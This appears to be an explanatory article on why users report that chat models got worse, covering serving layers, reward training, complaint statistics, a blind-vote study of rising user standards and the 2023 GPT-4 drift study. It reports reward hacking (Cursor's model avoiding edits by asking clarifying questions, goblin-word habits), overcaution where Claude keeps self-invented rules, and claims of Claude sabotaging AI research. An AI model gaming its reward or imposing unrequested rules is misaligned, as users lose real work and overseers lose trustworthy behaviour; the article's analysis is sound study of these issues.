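# User reports that a chat model got worse, and how to find the cause

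## What can change behind a chat model, and what a complaint is evidence of

A chat model is a large language model that answers messages in a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Users often report that a model has got worse, saying that it has become lazy, gives shorter answers, refuses more, or fails at work it used to do well. GPT-4 drew such complaints in the second half of 2023, and most of its successors and rivals have drawn them since. Some of the reports described a regression, a real fall in quality on some task, but others came from people whose model had not changed.

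The two are hard to tell apart because the name in the menu refers to much more than a model. Several layers of software sit between the user's message and the answer, and the provider can change most of them without changing the model.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user picks a model in a coding product and types a request to rewrite a function and add tests for it.

The first thing to check is whether the model name refers to a fixed version. Developers who send requests through an API (the interface that lets one program call another) can usually ask for a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change. OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots "let you lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. For instance, OpenAI's *Changelog* says that requests for `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`.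 The format of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which also has no date, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI gave the reason for requesting a fixed version in a 2023 post, quoted in the thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* on its developer forum. The post said that most metrics had improved in the new model, but that performance on some tasks might have got worse.

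People who use the chat app have less control. The model name they see may refer to a router, software that picks a model for each message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 mini became the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The smaller model did not appear in the menu. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, so users could find out about a switch, but only if they suspected one and asked.

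Next, the product adds a system prompt, the instructions that the provider or a developer places before the user's message. Users do not normally see it, but OpenAI announced a change on 22 January 2026, when it rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make that personality more conversational.

The harness is the software around the model, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that manages its context, tools and settings. It determines which files the model receives and how much of the earlier session, so a bug there can make a capable model look forgetful. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported that in spring 2026 changes to Claude Code's harness, system prompt and effort setting produced what felt to users like a vague, gradual decline, while the API was unaffected. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic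 says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, wrote that the company spent weeks implying that nothing was wrong before acknowledging the problems.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Users can often choose a level, but the provider decides how much thinking each level provides. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally lowered Extended as well. It restored Extended on 4 February and disclosed the error that day. For 25 days, users who chose Extended got less thinking than before, although the model and the setting's label were the same.

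The request then reaches the serving system, which is the hardware and software that run the model and choose each output token (a word or piece of a word). Only the provider, or the cloud company hosting the model, can change this layer. Anthropic says that parts such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic may change while the model ID stays the same, and calls an infrastructure update "the most likely cause" of unexpected behaviour from a model ID that was previously stable. Infrastructure bugs caused an earlier wave of complaints about Claude in 2025. Users may not be told about a change, either because the provider has not found the fault or because it chose not to disclose a deliberate change. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards weakened its answers to requests about frontier AI development, which according to the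 system card was "not visible to the user". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company made the limits visible after researchers protested. Fable 5's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity had carried a notice from the start.

The core of a chat model is its weights, the numbers set during training. They do not change while people use the model. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction lasts only as long as it remains in the model's context. Only the provider can replace a hosted model's weights, and what it tells users varies. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name. OpenAI described the new style but did not say which part of the system it had changed. A year earlier, it replaced the o4-mini snapshot in ChatGPT, then withdrew the replacement within a week because automated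 monitoring detected more content flags. The release notes list the withdrawal but not the deployment.

The model's weights produce a probability for every possible next token, and the serving system normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get different answers on the same afternoon. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) described Claude Sonnet 5 flatly refusing to help with a short story about aliens and religion. When he entered the same prompts in a new conversation, the model went through the whole scenario without objection.

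The user's verdict comes last. It depends on both the answer and the standard the user judges it by, which the provider neither sets nor sees.

### How training makes the weights

Developers train the weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should reply. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward function scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

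The score can come from human ratings, usually through a second model trained to predict what raters would prefer, or from an automatic check. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, used automatic checks for its Composer 2.5 model. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, the model received a codebase with extensive tests, removed a chosen feature, and then had to rebuild it, with the test results as the reward.

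In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average reward large:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(t,y)\,], \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid t)$$

Here $t$ is a task, $y$ is the model's answer and $r$ is the proxy reward, the score that training maximises. The designers care about the true quality $q(t,y)$, which does not appear in the formula. Training improves the model where $r$ and $q$ agree, but it also strengthens any feature of an answer that raises $r$ without raising $q$. Reward exploitation is behaviour that a model learned because it scored well on the reward, though it was not what the designers wanted.

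*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained with a reward meant to encourage playful language. When its researchers later compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", they found that the reward had unintentionally favoured answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic. During training, goblin mentions also became more frequent without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate, and some of the model's answers containing goblins went back into later fine-tuning data.

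### Five explanations for one complaint

A user complains when the quality of an answer falls below the standard $b$ that the user holds it to. The rate of complaints is then roughly

$$\Pr[\,q(t,y) < b\,], \qquad t \sim D, \quad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid t, c, s)$$

where $D$ is the mix of tasks that users bring, $c$ is everything the system prompt and harness add, and $s$ stands for the settings and the serving system. (This leaves out users who are annoyed and keep it to themselves.) Each term gives a different account of "it got worse".

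- **New weights** ($\theta$). The provider has replaced the model, and the new one does worse on this user's tasks. Reward exploitation is one possible reason. Training can also lower quality in other ways, for example when developers improve one skill at the cost of another or restrict a capability on purpose.
- **A serving fault** ($s$). The weights are the same, but the system that runs them sends requests to the wrong place or picks tokens wrongly.
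- **A changed prompt or setting** ($c$ or $s$). Somebody has edited the system prompt, updated the harness or lowered the reasoning effort.
- **Harder tasks** ($D$). People who succeed with small jobs go on to bring larger ones, and the failure rate climbs with the difficulty.
- **Rising standards** ($b$). Users judge the same answers more harshly than before, because they expect more or look more closely.

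Suppose the user who wanted a function rewritten with tests gets the function but no tests. The model may have new weights, trained with raters who preferred short replies. A routing fault may have sent the request to a weaker model, or a new line in the system prompt may have asked for brevity. The function may have been three times as long as last month's. Or the model may always have left out the tests, and the user did not mind last month. In every case, the user would post the same complaint on Reddit, that Claude or ChatGPT has got lazy.

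Measurements are still ambiguous if they combine the terms. During the Claude complaints of 2026, a testing platform called BridgeBench reported that accuracy had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. The two runs had used different sets of tasks, as the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out in TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount*, and the change was modest on the tasks they shared. Most of the apparent fall came from $D$. The term $b$ can also change. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* summarised research in November 2026 in which voters in blind comparisons on a public site grew harsher over time towards models that had not changed.

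Chance alone also produces some complaints. Suppose an unchanged model fails a certain kind of request 5% of the time. The probability of three failures in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If a million people each send three such requests in a week, about 125 of them will see the model fail every time, and those are the people most likely to post about it.

### What fixed weights rule out

While the weights $\theta$ stay the same, so does the probability of every answer to a given input under given settings. A model learns to exploit its reward during training, and a released snapshot is no longer trained. Any habit that the reward encouraged is therefore present from the first day and cannot grow stronger while the weights are fixed.

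The date when complaints begin is therefore informative. Complaints that begin when a new version arrives are compatible with a training fault or with a new system prompt released alongside it. If they begin after months of satisfaction with the same version, that is evidence against a training fault and for a change in the other layers or in the users themselves. Grush's trouble with Claude began before Sonnet 5 came out and affected several models, including the older Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet 4.6 did start to refuse more that summer, its training is an unlikely cause. He suspected that Anthropic had tightened its guardrails, which would fit, but he was guessing, and he was comparing against his memory of earlier conversations.

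The inference can fail if people notice a fault late. OpenAI measured a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" after GPT-5.1 launched, did not find this especially alarming, and traced the cause only after GPT-5.4. A single use of the word is easy to overlook. Laziness on long tasks could similarly go unnoticed until enough people try them.

Changing the inputs can also make a habit already in the weights appear more or less often. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped in mid-March 2026 because OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality, without retraining the model. Conversely, a new system prompt could expose an exploited habit that the old prompt had kept rare. Complaints would then start mid-version because of the new prompt, even though the habit came from training.

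A provider can also replace a model's weights without changing its name. Anthropic promises fixed weights for API requests that use a model ID, but an alias or a name in a chat app may come with no such promise. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into a reward, retrains the model on it and releases new weights under the same name as often as every five hours. On that schedule, a model can start exploiting flaws in its reward within a day, and Cursor's model did find one to exploit. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The editing rate would have fallen sharply if the team had not caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. To a programmer,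 the model would have seemed to get lazier in the middle of a version, and training would have been the cause.

### A complaint from November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, posted that Claude models try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". The claim drew nearly three million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Three days later a developer known as Astropulse posted results from two image models trained on his own work. The version he built with Claude had trained for 24,000 steps and the one built with Google's Gemini Neon for only 4,000, and he offered the comparison as evidence that Claude had hobbled his project. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work and that the model sometimes makes mistakes, as Deccan Chronicle's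 *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported.

In his fuller answer, which РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* relayed from TechCrunch, Arbus denied that Anthropic degrades answers about AI research at serving time, apart from Fable 5's first two days in June. He confirmed that the company had limited some research capabilities of a later version, Fable 5.2, and attributed part of what users had seen to overcaution, in which Claude keeps following rules it made up for itself during a long task. Training could well have produced this overcaution unintentionally, though nothing he said shows that a reward favoured it.

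His denial carries limited weight because the company had hidden a restriction of just this kind five months earlier. The users' evidence is weak too. Schirano complained that Claude, when confronted, would admit a mistake but not explain it. The founder Drew Breunig objected that questioning the model proves nothing, because after a failed session it nearly always apologises, even when its decision was right. Astropulse compared Claude with a competitor on one project, but not with an earlier run of Claude on the same work, so the comparison cannot show that Claude got worse or which layer was responsible. The disclosure in June may also have made users more suspicious. A developer who knows that Anthropic once secretly weakened answers has good reason to check the code Claude writes more closely, and will find mistakes that would have gone unnoticed in May.

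## Testing whether the users' standards changed

By July 2023, users had complained for weeks that GPT-4 had become lazier and dumber. On 13 July, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president for product, replied on Twitter that each new version was smarter than the one before. He offered another explanation for the complaints: "When you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before." He called this a hypothesis and asked users for examples of regressions, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI executive says the company hasn't 'made GPT-4 dumber'* (2023). The Decoder's *OpenAI* mentions one reply to the post in which GPT-4 found the correct answer only on the second attempt, which Welinder attributed to a bug. Willison (2023), an outside developer, also thought it more likely that people were seeing more flaws now that the novelty had worn off, but he objected that OpenAI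 kept changing the platform without release notes.

If Welinder was right, complaints could rise even if the model had not changed, so the number of complaints is not enough to determine whether the model changed.

### What moves a complaint count

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, break the number of complaints in a week into its parts. In slightly simplified notation,

$$C_t = \pi_t \, V_t \, f_t + u_t$$

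where $V_t$ is the number of sessions, $f_t$ is the share that fail, $\pi_t$ is the probability that a user who meets a failure reports it, and $u_t$ is noise. Suppose people have a million conversations a week with a model, 5% of them disappoint, and one disappointed user in a thousand posts about it. That makes 50 complaints. The count doubles if the model starts to fail twice as often. It also doubles if usage doubles, if a news story makes people twice as ready to post, or if users come to reject 10% of the same answers.

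Comparison with a second category of complaint can remove some of this ambiguity. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, and tracked the ratio of support tickets about interviews to tickets about technical issues. Extra traffic raises both numbers, so it cancels out of the ratio. The ratio fell by about 10% a month, but they concluded only that the agent had probably improved, because even that conclusion depends on a stable $\pi_t$.

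Publicity can change $\pi_t$ by different amounts for different kinds of complaint. A story that Claude has become lazy would mainly encourage people to report that Claude is lazy, so complaints about its billing would be a poor control. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some enthusiasts took a study comparing two 2023 versions of GPT-4 as proof of what they had noticed themselves, and news outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Nobody knows how many complaints those headlines added.

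Medicine has better counts of complaints. *The Nocebo Effect*, a review of harms that patients experience because they expect them, describes a surge in side-effect reports after New Zealand pharmacies switched to a new version of the thyroid tablet Eltroxin in 2007 and 2008. The new tablet had the same active ingredient but looked and tasted different. Reports went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, a nearly 2,000-fold rise in the rate.

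The example is not clear-cut, because the new tablet also dissolved at a different rate. Israel had a similar change of formulation in 2011. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* recounts that health professionals there received reports of under- and overactive thyroids before they knew the tablet had changed, so those first reports did not come from doctors looking for problems with a new product. The health ministry later had the company warn doctors and patients that the change called for close monitoring.

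The complaints about sudden acceleration in Toyota cars raised the same problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA engineers had found no electronic cause. But the regulator had already identified two mechanical defects, sticking pedals and pedals that floor mats could trap, and Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles for them. The Safety Record (2011), published by a consultancy with an interest in the dispute, cited a statistical analysis of complaints that owners had made before any news reports. Owners of Camrys with electronic throttle control had reported the problem significantly more often than owners of Camrys without it. The analysis does not overturn NASA's finding, but its design is good because news coverage cannot explain a difference in complaints between two versions if that difference existed before the coverage began.

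Anyone who counts complaints about a chat model can use the same design by dating each complaint by the failed conversation, which may have happened weeks before the user posted about it, and comparing versions over the period before the first headlines. This reduces the effect of publicity on $\pi_t$, but it doesn't control for users' standards, which can rise without any news story.

### Blind votes on models that did not change

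To tell whether users' standards or a model's quality changed, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged model many times over a long period, without knowing which model it is. The Chatbot Arena platform happened to collect such judgments. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an open platform that ranks language models by visitors' preferences. A visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor then votes that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad, and learns the models' names only after voting.

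The research on harsher voters that Rzeczpospolita summarised in November 2026 used these votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) kept only the votes in the site's public log that compared two models with fixed versions. Of these models, 33 were dated snapshots such as `gpt-4-0613` and 73 were open-weight models, whose developers had published the weights as a single release. They dropped 23 aliases, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

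Their model of a vote has two perceived qualities, $q_a$ and $q_b$, and a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. (This threshold plays the part of the user's standard $b$ in the probability of a complaint, $\Pr[\,q < b\,]$, and $r$ no longer stands for the reward.) The voter chooses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

and otherwise votes for the better answer, or a tie. Suppose a voter would score the two answers 6 and 4 out of 10. With a threshold of 5 the first answer wins. With a threshold of 7 the vote is "both are bad", although the first answer is still better than the second.

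For a fixed pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes can rise because $r$ rises, or because voters look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers the perceived $q$. Chen and colleagues count either change as a rising standard. The share can also rise because the answers got worse, for instance if people asked harder questions or the serving system changed.

They estimated the trend with a regression:

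$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_t + \mathbf{x}_i'\gamma + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ at time $t$ was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds optional controls for the prompt. The term $\alpha_p$ is a fixed effect, a separate baseline for each pair. It accounts for how good the two models are, so $\beta$ reflects only how verdicts on a pair changed relative to that pair's average. Without it, the arrival of better models would have hidden any rise in "both are bad" votes within pairs.

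Adaptation-level theory, which Harry Helson set out in 1964, predicts a positive $\beta$. In this theory, people judge each thing against a reference level built up from everything of its kind that they have experienced. As chat models improve, the reference level rises and an unchanged model seems worse. Using a better rival would therefore be enough to make GPT-4 seem worse, whereas Welinder's hypothesis is that people discover GPT-4's faults by using GPT-4 itself. Another possibility, from research on online reviews, is that more critical customers replace the early enthusiasts and no individual gets harsher.

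### Harsher verdicts, stable preferences

For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). By August 2024, it was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023.

Few pairs lasted that long on the site. Half the votes were on pairs that people judged for about two months or less, and 92% of the votes came in 2024, so the estimate of the long climb combines many short, overlapping estimates. The most direct evidence comes from the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. One of these pairs was `gpt-4-0613` against `claude-2.0`, two of the strongest models of 2023.

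The voters' preferences between models hardly moved. In 2024, when people picked a winner, they picked the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95% interval for the change over that period runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. If users had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones, as Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?* claimed, the stronger model's share would have fallen towards 50%. It did fall during 2023, when there were few votes and most of the models were early ones, so the claim of stability holds only from about December 2023.

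Absolute judgments, such as whether an answer is good enough, rely on a remembered standard that can drift, whereas judging which of two answers is better only requires looking at them. But rankings built from these relative votes can be fragile. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model came first. This fragility matters when two models are nearly level, but much less for an average over 587,377 decisive votes on pairs with a clear gap in strength, though such an average could hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

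Individual voters became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters for at least a month and compared each voter only with that voter's own earlier votes. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among a smaller set of people who had judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though with a standard error of 0.68. A change in who was voting would not produce these increases. Newcomers were also harsher, and for each month later that a voter arrived, the first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

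The data partly support Welinder's hypothesis. Within the same month, people who had voted at least ten times before rejected both answers 2.56 points more often than less experienced voters. Controlling for the number of earlier votes lowers the within-voter trend from 1.90 to 1.50, so experience on the site accounts for about a fifth of the trend. Later newcomers were harsher than earlier newcomers, even though neither group had any recorded experience on the site. This fits Helson's account better, because the later newcomers could have used good models elsewhere.

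Seeing a strong model once did not change a visitor's next vote, so if visitors judge answers against a reference level, that level moves slowly. Across the whole site, it seems to have risen as fast as the models improved. Chen and colleagues estimated that a typical model of August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

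### Could the answers have got worse anyway?

The weights were fixed, but the prompts, the serving system and the website could have changed. Chen and colleagues checked each of these, and the trend stayed positive in all 28 versions of the regression, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

The data did not include the text of prompts or answers, only labels that the site had attached to each prompt, such as its language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags for difficulty. Controlling for these labels left a trend of 1.63 points. On easy, single-turn English prompts, the trend was 1.30 points. People might still have asked harder questions in ways the labels don't capture. According to one calculation, selection on such hidden features would have to be 36 times as strong as selection on the recorded ones to erase the trend. That figure assumes that a complete description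 of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If it could explain 10%, the factor drops to 2.7, so hidden differences between prompts could more easily account for the trend.

To check for changes in the serving system, they tracked answer length, assuming that a new system prompt or output limit would usually change how much a model writes. Only eight of the 40 models they could check kept a stable length. Answers from `claude-3-opus-20240229` shrank by 3.2% a month, and those from `llama-3-70b-instruct` grew by 5.9%. The Llama model's weights were public and fixed, so either its host changed something or users were making different requests. Among pairs of length-stable models, the trend was 1.16 points a month, well below the main estimate but still clear. This test would miss a serving fault that garbles answers without changing their length.

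The website's code changed 56 times in the period. Measured only between those changes, the trend was 1.03 points a month. The eleven largest changes produced jumps no bigger than those Chen and colleagues found at arbitrary dates.

The strictest versions of these checks give similar trends of 0.97 points a month for length-stable snapshots, 1.03 between any two changes to the site, and 1.10 for pairs that people judged over at least six months. These subsets cover different models and periods, so the gap between them and the headline figure of 1.71 does not measure how much of the rise came from the answers. Still, about one point a month is a safer estimate than 1.71, or than the annual rate of about 21 points that Chen and colleagues derive from it.

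The rise was also less smooth than we would expect from a slowly moving reference. The share jumped by almost five points when GPT-4o was added to the site in May 2024, but it had dipped slightly when another leading model was added in April. In the last week of the log, it jumped by 8.7 points as daily traffic rose by nearly a third. New visitors may have brought different questions or a different standard. Without that week, the overall trend is 1.56.

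The site identified voters by network address. Several people can share an address, so some of the apparent change within a voter may be one member of a household replacing another. A regular voter whose network address changes looks like a newcomer. The voters had also chosen to visit a site for comparing AI models, and the general public may adapt at a different pace.

The study also does not show why standards rose. The average quality of the models on Arena improved almost linearly over those months (its correlation with the date is 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over the same period would fit the data equally well. The votes do not show whether voters expected more or looked more closely.

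The data stop in August 2024, and what happened afterwards is unclear. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026), Peter Gostev of Arena showed that the share of "both are bad" votes in battles among the site's top 25 models fell from 17–20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, to about 12% after OpenAI released o1 and about 9% by early 2026. Gostev thought that people's expectations and prompts had kept shifting, but the top 25 changes with every release, so his figures don't measure how fast they shifted. At most they suggest that models have since improved faster than users' standards have risen.

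### Correcting for the drift with unchanged models

A common way to handle inconsistent raters is to have two of them score the same material. When a second reviewer joined the evaluation of Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent, that reviewer scored the same batches of interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. As a result, the average score looked flat from March to August 2026, although the agent had improved on either reviewer's own scale. Comparing two raters shows whether one is stricter than the other, but it can't distinguish both becoming stricter together from the agent getting worse.

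An unchanged model in the rating stream can expose a shift that all the raters share. Chen and colleagues tested this on the eighteen fixed models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model they estimated how far the "both are bad" share had moved each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted this monthly shift from the votes on the model's own pairs:

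$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i - \hat{\delta}^{(-k)}_{m}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if vote $i$ was "both are bad", $m$ is the month of the vote, and $\hat{\delta}^{(-k)}_{m}$ is the shift in that month on pairs without model $k$. Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models seemed to have got worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all of them. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month, and three models still had a significant rise.

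A provider could do the same with its own ratings. Suppose raters reject 12% of a product's answers in March and 19% in June, while their rejection rate for an unchanged reference model rises from 20% to 25%. The product's rate rose seven points and the reference's rose five, which leaves two points for the provider to investigate. The same people have to rate both models in the same period, on the same kinds of task and without seeing the models' names. The reference must also stay fixed, so an open-weight model on the provider's own machines, with its settings written down, is safer than a snapshot that another company serves.

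Someone who wants to know whether the product changed should subtract the shift in users' standards. A company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied should also look at the uncorrected figure, because customers who now need more are really less satisfied. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both.

The wording of the rating form matters too. Zhang and Esposito's two reviewers disagreed most about degree, such as whether a pause was too long, and agreed on events, such as whether the video froze. Ratings for "Did the answer include the tests the user asked for?" should therefore drift less than ratings for "Was the answer thorough?", though the data cover differences between reviewers, not changes in one reviewer over time.

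### Comparing saved answers with new ones

None of this gives a provider grounds to dismiss a particular complaint. At 1.71 points a month, a person who judges a hundred pairs would reject about two more than a month earlier. That can increase the number of complaints across millions of users, but it doesn't explain one user's sudden trouble well. The Arena study also excluded aliases, which chat apps often use as model names. Users' standards can rise while the product gets worse, and providers have confirmed faults behind several waves of complaints. Saved answers can help settle the separate question of whether a given user's answers have changed.

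Suppose the user who asks for functions with tests has kept the requests and answers from the spring. In the autumn, the user sends the same requests again with the same files and settings. A colleague puts each old answer next to the new one in random order, without dates or model names, and a rater who does not know which is which picks the better one. Because the rater judges both answers by the same standard on the same day, a rise in the standard should not favour either answer.

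Suppose the rater picks a winner for a hundred requests. If nothing has changed, the old answers will win between 40 and 60 times in about 96% of tests. If the old answers won 70 times, that would be strong evidence of a regression on this kind of work, though it would not show which layer caused it. Small regressions take many more requests to detect. If the rater would prefer the old answers 55% of the time, the test needs nearly 800 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

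The choice of requests can bias the comparison. People tend to save the answers that impressed them, and since a model's answers vary by chance, a new answer to the same request will often be worse even if the model hasn't changed. Using every request from one stretch of the log, including those that went badly, avoids this bias. Formatting can also reveal which answers are new if the product's style has changed.

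Saved answers can also be used to test whether raters' standards have changed, if raters score some of the answers a second time without being told. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this test in a study of phrasing in research papers. Two annotators marked items as annoying or not, and each saw 80 items twice. One annotator labeled 5.6% of items from 2026 papers "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, done on another day. Among the 80 repeats, however, that annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and none the other way. A shift of four percentage points would change only three or four labels in 80, so testing for a change in standards requires several hundred repeated items.

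Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters which answer in each pair of old and new answers is better, and whether each is acceptable. If a rater accepted the old answers in the spring, rejects them in the autumn, and has no preference between old and new, the rater's standard has changed. To find out whether the rater expects more or looks more closely, one can plant known errors in some of the saved answers. A rater who looks more closely will find more of these errors than before, while one who only expects more will find about as many but reject answers that used to pass.

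## The 2023 study of change in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

Users' standards cannot affect the result if an old and a new version of a model answer the same questions and a fixed rule scores the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in this way. They described the experiments in *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time* and in a longer paper. Their first version, published in July 2023, the month of Welinder's post, reported that GPT-4's accuracy on questions about prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

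Critics soon showed that this result, and another about code, depended heavily on how the researchers chose the questions and scored the answers. The researchers revised the paper, and Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, announced its publication in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Both snapshots are long out of date, but people comparing versions today can still make the same mistakes.

### Results on eight tasks

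The first version of the study had four tasks: recognising primes, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. The revision added four more. OpenAI had announced the snapshots and offered them through its API, so the researchers knew which version gave each answer. Detecting an unannounced change takes other tests. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.1, close to its minimum of zero.

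These are the revised paper's results on every task except the primes:

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Counting "happy" numbers, correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| 100 sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| 1,506 opinion-poll questions, answered | 97.6% → 22.1% | up 2 points |
| 50 programming problems, accepted as written | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
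| The same programs without added text, accepted | 52.0% → 70.0% | 46.0% → 48.0% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia passages, exact match | 1.2% → 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% → 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| 467 visual puzzles, exact match | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

The two models often moved in opposite directions, and some of the declines were not losses of quality. GPT-4 became safer when it answered fewer of the sensitive questions, because a model is not supposed to answer them. It also answered fewer questions disguised with a popular jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions), 31% in June compared with 78% in March. But the June snapshot refused in a single line, while the March snapshot gave reasons, and a user could reasonably dislike that change.

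GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all the opinion questions in June, but 27% of its answers differed from those in March. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers ran each snapshot twice. The two runs differed on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, so most of the 27% was due to the change in version.

An average can also hide changes that matter to individual users. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. It could therefore have gone from right to wrong on as many as 8% of the questions and from wrong to right on 4%. Users who relied on the answers that became wrong would have had good reason to complain, even though the average had barely moved.

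### Five hundred numbers with the same answer

The prime-number test used questions such as "Is 7937 a prime number?", with instructions to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always "[Yes]".

The numbers came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model that gives a wrong answer will also give a false reason for it. The researchers picked 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 because a model that answered "not prime" would have to name factors, which they could check. The right answer was always yes. That suited their experiment, but when the same set is used as a test of mathematics, a model that answers yes to everything gets a perfect score.

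In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite numbers (numbers with factors other than 1 and themselves). GPT-4 called almost all of them prime in its March version and composite in its June version. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

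Chen, Zaharia and Zou's revised test had 1,000 numbers, half of them prime and half composite. On these GPT-4 fell from 84% to 51%, and GPT-3.5 again did much better in June than in March. Some simple rules that involve no search for factors help to interpret GPT-4's scores:

| How the answers are chosen | 500 primes | 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% |
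| "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51% |

A model that switched from always saying "prime" to always saying "composite" would fall from 100% to 0% on the first test and stay at 50% on the second. Its default answer would have changed, but it could not recognise primes before or after the switch. The June snapshot's two scores are almost exactly those of a model that always says "composite".

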